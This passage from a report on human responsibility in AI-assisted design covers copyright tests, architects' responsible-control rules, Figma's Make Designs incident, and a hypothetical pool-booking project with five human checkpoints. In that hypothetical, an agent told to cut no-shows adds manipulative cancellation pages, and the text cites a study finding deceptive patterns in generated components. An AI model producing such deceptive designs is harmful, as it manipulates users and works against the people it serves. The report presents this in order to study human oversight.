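| Revised the prompt several hundred times | No, though Allen disputes this | Possible, with records of her choices | Possible, if she settled on a specific design herself |
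| Reworked a generated image by hand | Yes, for her changes | Likely, with records | Possible, if the complete design became her own idea |
| Drew the chair and had a model render it | Yes, for what remains visible of her drawing | Likely | Yes, if her drawing shows the whole design and it is new |

### Responsible control and the architect's seal

None of these tests checks whether the chair will tip over. Architects, by contrast, work under a rule about who answers for a design. In the United States, an architect signs and seals the technical documents for a building, and she may generally do so only if she prepared them or had "responsible control" over their preparation. The seal does not certify that the design is original. State licensing boards enforce the rule, and their national organization, the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), publishes model wording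 for it.

An older definition in the *National Council of Architectural Registration Boards Rules of Conduct* requires control over the documents and "detailed professional knowledge" of their content "during their preparation", to the degree usual among competent architects. States vary the wording. The California Business and Professions Code mentions control during preparation but not detailed knowledge, while the rules published by the Iowa Legislature (2025) require direct knowledge and direct supervision.

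NCARB's members replaced the model definition in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The new definition, as NCARB quotes it in a survey about AI, requires an architect to exercise "ultimate authority" over the design and technical decisions and to have the "knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. It is more explicit about authority, but it no longer requires the architect to know the documents' content in detail while they are being prepared.

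The difference could matter a great deal for work with AI. Suppose the railway company wants a small station, and an agent produces sixty drawings overnight. The architect spends a week checking every dimension against the building code. She may catch each mistake and still not know that the agent put the ramp on the north side because its design was based on everybody arriving from the car park. It is doubtful that she had responsible control under the older definition, since she knew nothing about the drawings while the agent prepared them. Under the newer one, she could argue that she delegated the work and kept the authority to change it.

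Regulators argued about late review before AI became the issue. NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023) contains a proposal from Mississippi's board for an optional footnote to the model rules. Under the footnote, merely reviewing work by people the architect does not employ is not responsible control, and the architect must be involved before the documents are complete. NCARB's directors opposed the proposal by 14 votes to 0, though they did not argue that late review is enough. They objected that members had only just adopted the new definition, that the footnote would contradict it, and that most states did things differently.

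The same model rules do let an architect seal another architect's work after reviewing it and integrating it into her own. That exception makes sense because a licensed person prepared the work, whereas no licensed person is responsible for an AI model's work before the review.

NCARB adopted a statement on AI after 150 members of licensing boards discussed the subject in June 2024. It regards AI as a tool that cannot replace professional judgement, and it declined to assess particular products. It said architects must stay in responsible control and remain accountable for everything under their seal. NCARB also promised to reassess whether its definition of responsible control suits the use of AI. That reassessment does not seem to have reached a vote yet, since the three draft resolutions for 2026 on the agenda of the California Architects Board (2026) concern other matters.

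Mississippi has gone further on its own. Since 8 June 2026, a state rule has barred architects from delegating "critical decision-making responsibilities" to AI or other automated systems, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026* (2026). The board's summary does not specify which decisions are critical. The ramp's position could well be one of them, but an architect who never learned that the agent had chosen it would not know she had delegated it.

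Engineers in North Carolina have a stricter rule that is easier to check. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) requires them to oversee all the data that goes into an AI program and to be able to reproduce its output without the program, which shows that they understand the output. The Zhangjiagang court also looked at reproduction, but Feng had to get the same chair from the same generator to show that the image came from Feng's choices. The engineers' rule suits a calculation with one right answer better than a floor plan with thousands of good ones. For a floor plan, a more sensible demand might be that the architect can explain each important choice.

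Most of the designers in this report's examples have no professional seal. Nobody needs a licence to publish a sign-up page or a game, so the company has to decide who answers for the design, as the software company Figma had to do in public.

### Figma and the weather app

In late June 2024, Figma presented Make Designs, a feature that generated app layouts from a prompt, at its annual Config conference. Within days, Andy Allen, who runs Not Boring Software, showed that asking it for a "weather app" produced several designs almost identical to Apple's Weather app. According to 404 Media's *Figma Disables AI App Design Tool After It Copied Apple’s Weather App*, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, had the feature switched off. He wrote that it was ultimately his fault for not insisting on better quality checks and for pushing the team hard to meet the conference deadline.

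Andy Allen suspected that Figma had trained the tool on existing apps. Fast Company Middle East reports that Field denied this and pointed to design systems that Figma had commissioned. A design system is a library of components, such as buttons and cards, with examples of how to combine them.

AppleInsider's *Figma's AI duplication of Apple designs due to a lack of vetting* summarises Figma's later explanation of what it had checked. Make Designs used ready-made models, including GPT-4o, without further training. It gave them the user's prompt and information from two large design systems, and the models picked and arranged the components. Figma said it had carefully reviewed the design systems throughout development. In the week before Config, however, it added new components and example screens, which it admitted it "simply didn't vet" carefully enough. Some closely resembled real apps.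 AppleInsider does not name anyone who approved the additions, or report whether anyone had to.

Figma had therefore approved an earlier version of the library than the one customers used. Field wrote that the team found the problem within hours of seeing the complaint, and Figma could remove the components because it controlled the library. If the resemblance had come from GPT-4o's training data, Figma could still have withdrawn the feature, but it might never have found out why the designs looked like Apple's.

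Field was a suitable person to take the blame because he could have moved the deadline or demanded another review. In public, at least, no junior designer became a moral crumple zone. But this account comes from the company, and an apology from a senior leader can also stop people from investigating what went wrong at lower levels.

If a freelance designer had used Figma's Make Designs that week to create a weather app for a client, and Apple had complained, the client would have turned to her. She couldn't inspect what Figma had added to the library, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for that. But she could have compared her screens with Apple's, one of the best-known weather apps, as Andy Allen did, and the client could reasonably ask why she hadn't. Both she and Figma are responsible for what they could have checked.

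### Why owning and answering need different evidence

A court found that Feng had no copyright in the images of the butterfly chairs. That judgment would not help the companies that made and sold the chairs if one tipped over with a child in it. They would have to explain how they had tested its stability, which even a complete history of prompts and revisions would not show. Who thought of the wings is a separate question that can't be settled from the test results.

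Evidence of ownership shows where a design came from. It consists of dated sketches, prompts, rejected versions and files that record changes made by hand, and it can be complete without mentioning anyone who has to use the design. To answer for the design's effects, a person needs evidence of what she knew about the tool and the design, what she could change, whom she consulted and what happened when those people tried the design. Some of this evidence arrives only after release, for example once cleaners have been lifting a container for six months. She may have to change or withdraw the design then, even though its origin is already settled.

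A designer who wants copyright has a reason to play down the model's part in a project, but if the design injures someone, she has a reason to emphasize it. Her studio might then call the model a tool in one document and an autonomous agent in another. Records made during the work are harder to slant this way, because nobody yet knows whether copyright or liability will be at issue.

More human work on a design can strengthen the claim to own it, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has examined the design's effects. A designer could redraw the newspaper container line by line and secure the rights in its shape without finding out how much it weighs when full.

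## Checkpoints from brief to release

A checkpoint is a planned point in a project where a named person must make a decision and has the power to change or stop what follows. A meeting where nobody has that power is only a status meeting. For example, if a company wants somebody to lift a full container before the factory makes four hundred, it has to decide who will do it, when, and what happens if the container is too heavy.

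Five checkpoints would cover framing, concepts, selection and values. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, but researchers have tested tools and exercises that resemble parts of it. The other parts are inferences from the experiments on fixation, default values and AI rankings.

Imagine a town wants an online service for booking and cancelling places at its public swimming pool. Each session has forty places. Many sessions sell out, yet the lifeguards often see empty lanes because people book and don't come. Noor leads the design. Tomas manages the pool and will be accountable for the service. Joan works at reception and takes the phone calls.

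If Noor simply asks a model for "a modern booking service that reduces cancellations", it might return something familiar from commercial sites. Booking takes three taps. To cancel, a swimmer has to log in, find the booking, give a reason and get past a screen with a large "Keep my place" button and a small grey link. With checkpoints, the project would look like this:

| Checkpoint | What goes in | Who decides | What the team records | What the decision can stop | How it fails |
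|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before generation | What swimmers and staff have said about the problem | Tomas | Framing, values, criteria, grounds for rejection and first sketches | Any use of a model | A model writes the page, or the team writes it afterwards |
| 2. The model's assumptions | A list of what the model inferred, and one rough draft | Noor, with Joan | Each assumption, marked as accepted, changed or unknown | The generation of concepts | People tick every line |
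| 3. Real differences | All concepts, from people and from the model | A designer who made none of them | One sentence on how each concept works | The move to selection | New colours count as new concepts |
| 4. Ranking | The remaining concepts and the criteria | Tomas, after everyone has ranked alone | First rankings, and reasons for later changes | Detailed design | People have already seen the AI's ranking |
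| 5. Release | The exact version that will go live | Tomas | What he tried, what he found and his signature | The release | He sees only screenshots, the night before the launch |

### Before anyone opens the tool

Tomas starts by saying that people cancel too often. Joan disagrees, because people who cancel ring her and she gives their place to someone else. The trouble comes from those who don't ring. After an hour, the team writes down a different problem from Tomas's, which is that places stay empty while other people want them.

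The main value is fair access to the pool. Based on this value, the team writes a norm that people should be able to give up a place as soon as they know they can't come. To meet the norm, the team requires that cancelling take no more steps than booking, which anyone can check. The team also agrees to reject any concept that makes swimmers phone, explain themselves or dismiss an offer before they can cancel, even if it is expected to prevent many cancellations.

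Then everyone sketches alone for fifteen minutes. Noor draws a reminder text that swimmers can answer with "no". Joan draws a waiting list that fills free places automatically. A lifeguard suggests dropping bookings on quiet mornings and showing online how full the pool is.

The team does this first because whoever presents first determines what the others have to argue against. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, an essay by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew that the British Design Council published in 2026, describes a team redesigning a public service. The lead researcher had analysed the interviews himself, but the project's sponsor had already received an AI summary and asked why the two differed. Experienced researchers found that their objections to the fluent summary sounded defensive. That team solved the problem by having people do their analysis before the AI did. The essay presents the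 case as real but doesn't name the project, so readers can't check how much the new order improved the service.

The evidence for sketching is limited. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) asked nine design students to create app mascots using an image generator. Each student spent twenty minutes instructing it by typing, twenty by drawing, and twenty by drawing with a few descriptive tags. The students used the generated images as inspiration and sketched their own ideas on paper.

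Students produced 55 ideas with typing, 68 with drawing and 54 with drawing plus tags. Drawing's lead may be due to chance, since the researchers' model gave only a 74 per cent probability that drawing increases the number of ideas. Variety and quality did not differ reliably, and the ideas were probably slightly less original when students added tags. Students also found it harder to express their intentions by drawing alone, enjoyed it less and preferred typing.

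These students drew in order to instruct a generator, so the study didn't test whether a team should sketch before opening one. The advice to sketch first is an inference, mainly from the Midjourney experiment on fixation and the H&M study of ownership. But the students' reactions still matter, because designers are unlikely to keep up an exercise that they dislike and that brings no visible benefit.

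The team can also become too attached to its own sketches. Noor may defend her text message as stubbornly as she would have defended a model's first proposal. Having three people draw separately reduces this risk because they will be attached to different ideas.

### What the model took for granted

Noor now gives the model the team's page, but asks it to list its assumptions before it produces any screens. The list includes the assumptions that every swimmer has a smartphone, that each booking is for one person, and that the service succeeds if cancellations fall.

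Joan strikes out the first two immediately but takes longer over the third because it sounds reasonable. Suppose eight of the forty people booked for a session can't come. If cancelling is so tedious that only two of them do it, the pool can offer two places to others, and six stay empty. If cancelling is easy and six do it, the pool can offer six places, and only two are certain to stay empty. Counting cancellations would make the second service look three times as bad, so Noor changes the measure of success to the number of places that swimmers use.

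A list like this may leave out assumptions that still shape the design, so Noor also generates one rough draft, which nobody will develop further, and looks for anything the list doesn't mention. The draft refunds cancelled places as credit that expires after thirty days. Nobody had thought about refunds, so they go on the list as unknown until Tomas checks the town's rules.

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) presents the Proactive Co-Creator, a tool that lets users check a model's assumptions before it generates an image, story or video. After a user describes what they want, the tool shows a diagram with solid borders around the things they mentioned and dashed borders around those the model inferred. The user can set how freely the model adds things. For a cat party, a medium setting might add a party table, and a high setting might add a disco ball.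 The tool also asks clarifying questions with three to five possible answers each, plus a "You Decide" button for choices the user wants to leave to the model. The user can edit the diagram and check the revised prompt before the model generates anything.

Wang and Pushkarna of Google DeepMind tried the tool with eight people from their own institution, five of whom worked in AI research and engineering. After using it for half an hour, participants rated its effect on them from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. All eight said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did.

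One designer said the questions pointed out things they hadn't thought through. Another participant felt no ownership of the result because they had chosen from a set of options at every step and, by the end, no longer knew whether it was what they had originally wanted. A tool that reveals its assumptions can therefore still limit people to the options it offers.

The study had no control group, participants compared the tool with others from memory, and nobody judged whether their images and stories were better. It suggests that people like to see and correct assumptions, but not that doing so improves a design. The tool's diagram mostly shows the things in a scene and how they relate, so it would probably include a cancel button but might not include the idea that a cancellation is a loss. To find such an assumption, someone like Joan has to ask what the button is for. Ramalingam and colleagues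 suggest similar questions, such as which users the model's training data leaves out and what a dissenting view would look like.

### Eight concepts or two

The model returns eight concepts with different names, colours and layouts. Ravi, a designer from another department, writes one sentence for each about how an unused place gets to somebody who wants it, leaving out the concept's appearance. Six of his sentences describe the same process, in which the swimmer cancels on her account page and the place goes back on sale. In the other two, she gets a reminder and cancels from there.

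The eight concepts use only two different approaches. Noor's sketch of the text message belongs with the reminders, but Joan's waiting list and the lifeguard's open mornings each work differently, which brings the total to four. The team had agreed to compare at least three. If it had relied on the model alone, it would have had only two, and Ravi would have stopped the selection and sent everyone back to look for more.

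A team that needs a third concept by four o'clock to meet a quota may invent one that nobody would choose. Ravi can guard against this by counting a concept only if someone can argue for it for two minutes.

Two tools designed to encourage exploration have done well in comparisons with ChatGPT. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents HAICo, which separates exploring ideas from refining them. A user who wants a poster first sees a grid of cards that briefly describe ideas from remote fields such as mythology or internet culture. She can edit the cards or add her own, and she gets a full image only when she picks one. When she asks for a change to the image, the tool breaks the request into specific choices. She can return to the cards at any time.

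In the study, 24 people made one set of posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT. They explored an average of 2.88 distinct ideas with HAICo and 2.04 with ChatGPT. Raters gave the HAICo posters an average of 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and the ChatGPT posters 2.41. The HAICo posters were also more diverse, with an average distance between images of 0.48 compared with 0.36, but they were not detectably more useful for promoting the intended behaviour.

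None of the participants had formal design training, and 21 came from computing. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, though they didn't know which tool had produced each poster. Two participants felt they were mostly guiding and curating the system's ideas, while two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT because of the specific choices. The tools differed in many ways, so the results can't be credited entirely to separating exploring from refining.

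FlexMind, the tool that lists an idea's weaknesses and possible remedies, was tested more rigorously. Twenty design and engineering professionals spent half an hour on one problem with FlexMind and half an hour on another with ChatGPT. Both tools used the same language model. Yang and colleagues report that experts who didn't know which tool had produced an idea gave the FlexMind ideas an average of 3.18 out of 5 and the ChatGPT ideas 2.59. Participants looked up or generated weaknesses an average of 5.6 times with FlexMind and 0.5 times with ChatGPT.

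However, participants added about as many weaknesses of their own with FlexMind (1.50) as with ChatGPT (1.65). The extra criticism came from the model, and FlexMind didn't make participants more likely to find faults themselves. They may have thought hard about the model's criticism, and the better ideas suggest that it helped. But they also saw an average of 62.7 solutions with FlexMind and 18.1 with ChatGPT, which might explain part of the improvement.

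Neither tool tests, as Ravi did, whether a finished set of concepts contains real alternatives. The experiments support giving people time and structure to explore. Ravi's one-sentence method is an inference from the findings on convergence, but it takes less than an hour for eight concepts.

### Ranking before looking

Tomas, Joan, Noor and a swimmer who regularly brings three children rank the four concepts individually on paper, without talking, using the criteria from the first morning. Noor, Joan and the swimmer put the text message first. Tomas prefers the account page because he worries that the town will lose income if cancelling is too easy.

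Only then do they look at the model's ranking, which also puts the account page first. If Tomas had seen it before making his own, it would have looked like independent expert support for his choice, and the others might have given in. Now everybody knows that three people with different jobs and needs preferred something else before anyone had seen the model's ranking.

The team reads the model's reasons last and treats each one as a claim to check, because screeners at MIT Solve followed subjective rejections more often when they saw reasons, but didn't make better choices. One reason is that a parent who books for several children from one phone can't tell which booking a "no" will cancel. Joan recognises the problem at once, and Noor changes the message to name the child and the session. Tomas moves the text message to the top after Joan shows him how quickly she fills the places of people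 who ring, and he notes that her call records changed his mind.

The team has to give reasons for departing from its own first rankings. Many companies would instead ask people to justify departures from the AI's ranking. Under that rule, a tired team will soon learn to agree with the model, because only disagreement requires a written explanation.

This checkpoint has the clearest gap between what researchers have studied and what a design team would do. Yang and colleagues cite research on cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. That research is about decisions in general and aims to reduce overreliance on AI. The idea that ranking first leads a studio to choose better concepts is an inference.

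Ramalingam and colleagues describe an experiment that tested six ways to keep people from automatically deferring to AI, including confidence scores and reflective questions. More than half of the participants still followed the AI when it was wrong, and asking them to think more critically made them slower and less effective.

People who commit to an answer early may also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too little to AI predictions, more from overconfidence in their own information than from distrust of the AI. Tomas might have clung to his first ranking for the same reason. A first ranking should therefore be easy to change, as long as the person says what changed her mind.

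### The release that Tomas stopped

An agent builds the service over the next two weeks. Near the end, Noor asks it to "reduce no-shows a bit further" and approves the screenshots it sends back.

Five days before the launch, Tomas books a place on his own phone and tries to cancel it. Booking takes three steps, but cancelling takes five. He answers the reminder with "no" and receives a link to a page that asks for a reason. The next page has a large button offering him a different session and, below it, a small grey link labelled "cancel anyway". He checks this against the page from the first morning, which says that cancelling may take no more steps than booking, and refuses to sign.

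Noor removes both pages, and the town postpones the launch by three days. A "no" now cancels the swimmer's place immediately. The reply confirms the cancellation and gives her ten minutes to undo a mistake. The offer of another session was reasonable in itself, so Noor moves it into the confirmation, where the swimmer sees it after her place is cancelled.

Tomas could stop the release because he had a requirement to check the service against, used the real service, and had the authority and time to delay it. If the team had written only "user-friendly" as the requirement, Noor could have defended the extra pages as helpful. A better prompt could have prevented some of this, but not reliably. Even with twelve rules based on human values, more than a third of the generated shop components contained a deceptive design.

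When Tomas signs, he should record which version he tried, what he did with it and what he decided not to test. Figma's review of its component library was of little use for components added later, so any change after he signs should require a new signature. Tomas also shouldn't be the only person to try the service, since he knows what it is supposed to do and a swimmer who has never seen it will notice other problems.

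No experiment has compared designs with and without such a final review. The argument for it relies partly on an analogy with the responsible control rule for architects. The debate about that rule suggests that a late review alone may not be enough, but Tomas had known the project since the first morning.

### Cao's questions for the person who decides

A person can follow all five checkpoints and still fool herself about how much she decided. Cao offers fourteen questions for creators who want to examine this, modelled on the ones that investors put to the founders of new companies. An investor might ask what would make a founder give up a plan, for example, and Cao turns this into a question about which outputs a creator would reject. Cao doesn't assign the questions to stages of a project, but some suit particular checkpoints well. Noor might answer five of them like this:

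| Checkpoint | Cao's question, in short | Noor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What would I reject even if it looked impressive? | Anything that makes people explain why they can't come |
| 2 | Do I know what the AI suggested, rewrote or restructured? | It suggested counting cancellations, and I changed that |
| 3 | Can I think of a direction the system didn't offer? | The lifeguard could, with the open mornings, but I couldn't |
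| 4 | What did the AI produce that really changed my mind, and why? | The problem of families with one phone, because Joan recognised it |
| 5 | Did I decide the main turning points, or did the system's defaults? | Mostly I did, but I let the extra pages through |

Noor's last answer is the most useful because it tells her what to do differently next time. If all her answers were flattering, she would have reason to distrust them.

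Other questions in Cao's list are harder to answer alone. One is whether another person with a similar prompt would have produced almost the same work, which Noor could test by asking a colleague to try. Another is whether AI has improved the creator's judgment or only sped up their work.

The answers are more useful if Noor writes them down at each checkpoint, before she has a finished design to justify, and a colleague compares them with the project's history. Noor wouldn't have learned about swimmers without smartphones from any of the questions, so they can't replace Joan.

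### The same project with empty sign-offs

Now suppose that the town has the same five checkpoints but nobody has time for them.

Noor asks the model for concepts on the first day. When Tomas reminds her that the project needs a framing document, she has the model write one based on the concept she likes best. The document mentions accessibility, trust and a seamless experience. The model also lists 24 assumptions, including that the service should minimise cancellations, and Noor ticks all of them in two minutes.

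The eight concepts have different names, so the form for the third checkpoint reads "eight distinct directions explored". For the fourth, the team looks at the model's ranking in a meeting, agrees that the account page makes sense, and fills in the individual rankings afterwards. On the evening before the launch, Tomas receives forty screenshots and a request for his signature. The screenshots look professional, and he signs at ten past eleven.

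The service runs without crashing. Cancellations fall, and the town praises this in its monthly report. But more lanes are empty than before, because people who would once have rung Joan now give up halfway through the cancellation pages. Those who still ring her are angry.

This project has tidier records than the first one. Every form is complete, and there are no missed deadlines, crossed-out assumptions or disputes about the ranking. An auditor who looked only at the signatures would prefer this project.

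Even before generative AI, a company could buy markers and sticky notes, hold workshops and say that it had done them, without connecting them to what it later built. Ramalingam and colleagues cite Michael Hendrix of the design company IDEO, who called this the "theatre of innovation". Generative AI makes this easier, because it can write a convincing design rationale and research summary within hours. Several people may then review a design when none of them has decided what it should do and for whom.

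### Signs that a checkpoint works

The clearest sign that a checkpoint worked is that something changed because of it. In the first version of the pool project, the checkpoints led the team to rewrite the problem, strike out two assumptions and change a third, merge eight concepts into two, change a ranking and delay the launch. In the second version, none of the checkpoints changed anything.

Over several projects, a company can count the concepts that people rejected or redirected, the assumptions they corrected, the rankings they revised and the releases they stopped. If a checkpoint has led to no changes in twenty projects, it is more likely that people have stopped checking the work than that all of it was excellent.

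The number of rejected outputs is a weaker sign. Ramalingam and colleagues report that Zaha Hadid Architects takes only 10 to 15 per cent of its AI output forward to 3D modelling, and present this as an example of deliberate human control. The architects also set the brief and the constraints, which supports that view, but a low selection rate alone proves little. Lotte kept one poster out of forty, or 2.5 per cent, and none of her rejections influenced the next image. Reading the reasons for ten rejections is more informative, along with checking whether they refer to the criteria from the first checkpoint and whether the next round of concepts was different.

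Counting changes can also backfire if managers turn the count into a target, because a designer who needs three rejections a month will find three things to reject even if nothing is wrong with them. Occasionally planting a fault is a better check. Ravi could add a ninth concept, with a beautiful cancellation page that requires customers to phone, and see whether anybody objects.

### Why checking gets harder to keep up

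A town will probably be careful when it checks the first service it builds with AI. By the fifteenth service, the model will have improved and most checks will have found nothing, so someone will suggest combining the last three checks into one email.

Bastani and Cachon, who argue that better AI makes oversight more expensive, call the problem a "human-AI contracting paradox", as Knowledge at Wharton reports.

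A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the cost can rise. Suppose the town can't see whether a reviewer really examines a screen. It sees only whether the screen causes trouble later, and it pays her a bonus B for each screen that doesn't. Examining a screen costs her effort worth an amount c, and a proportion p of the screens is faulty. If she examines everything, she catches every fault and always gets the bonus. If she examines nothing, she loses the bonus only for the faulty screens, which costs her p × B per screen on average. Examining them is worth her while only if

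p × B ≥ c, which means B ≥ c ÷ p

If the effort is worth 2 euros and one screen in ten is faulty, the bonus must be at least 20 euros. If a better model produces only one faulty screen in a thousand, the bonus must be at least 2,000 euros. The town has to pay it for every screen that causes no trouble, which is all of them if she does her job, so honest checking becomes a hundred times as expensive with the better model.

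Many people would also do the job properly for less out of professional pride, but pride is hard to sustain when there is nothing to find. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, and Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* warns that giving AI systems too much authority can make people less motivated.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company may rationally delay using better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. The last option is reasonable for choosing a poster's colours, but with a service that decides who gets into a public pool, the town would be accepting failures on the swimmers' behalf.

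The town can also plant a fault in one screen out of ten and withhold the bonus when the reviewer misses it. This brings p back to at least one in ten, so 20 euros is enough again. It works only if the planted faults resemble the real ones and the reviewers know that such tests happen. Someone also has to remove every planted fault before the release.

Another solution is to check less of the work and choose carefully which parts to check. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that oversight costs less when people can tell where a system is likely to fail. Agarwal and colleagues similarly found that it was best to automate cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Dividing the work by confidence could help find broken links or unreadable text, but it would work badly for judgments about values, because a model can produce a grey "cancel anyway" link without any sign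 of uncertainty. The town would do better to sort the work by what is at stake and have people examine every screen where a swimmer pays, gives personal information or tries to leave.

In *Designing AI Systems that Preserve and Promote Human Creative Agency*, Barak-Medina proposes sorting the steps of creative work by how well people do them, how well AI does them and how central they are to people's creative expression. For a screenwriter, the premise and first draft would be more central than rewriting. The method is untested, but it could help a studio decide which work its designers should keep. It is a poor guide to what they should check, because work can matter to customers without being creative expression. Few designers regard refund rules as creative expression, for example, but the rules determine whether a customer who falls ill gets her money back.

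Small projects don't need all five checkpoints in full. For a poster about opening hours, Noor could write three sentences before she opens the tool and ask Joan to look at the result. If a team can do only two checkpoints, the first and the last are probably the best choice, because a reviewer needs a requirement that somebody wrote before the model's first proposal. Tomas tested the cancellation in about four minutes, but the test depended on a sentence that came out of a morning's argument with Joan.
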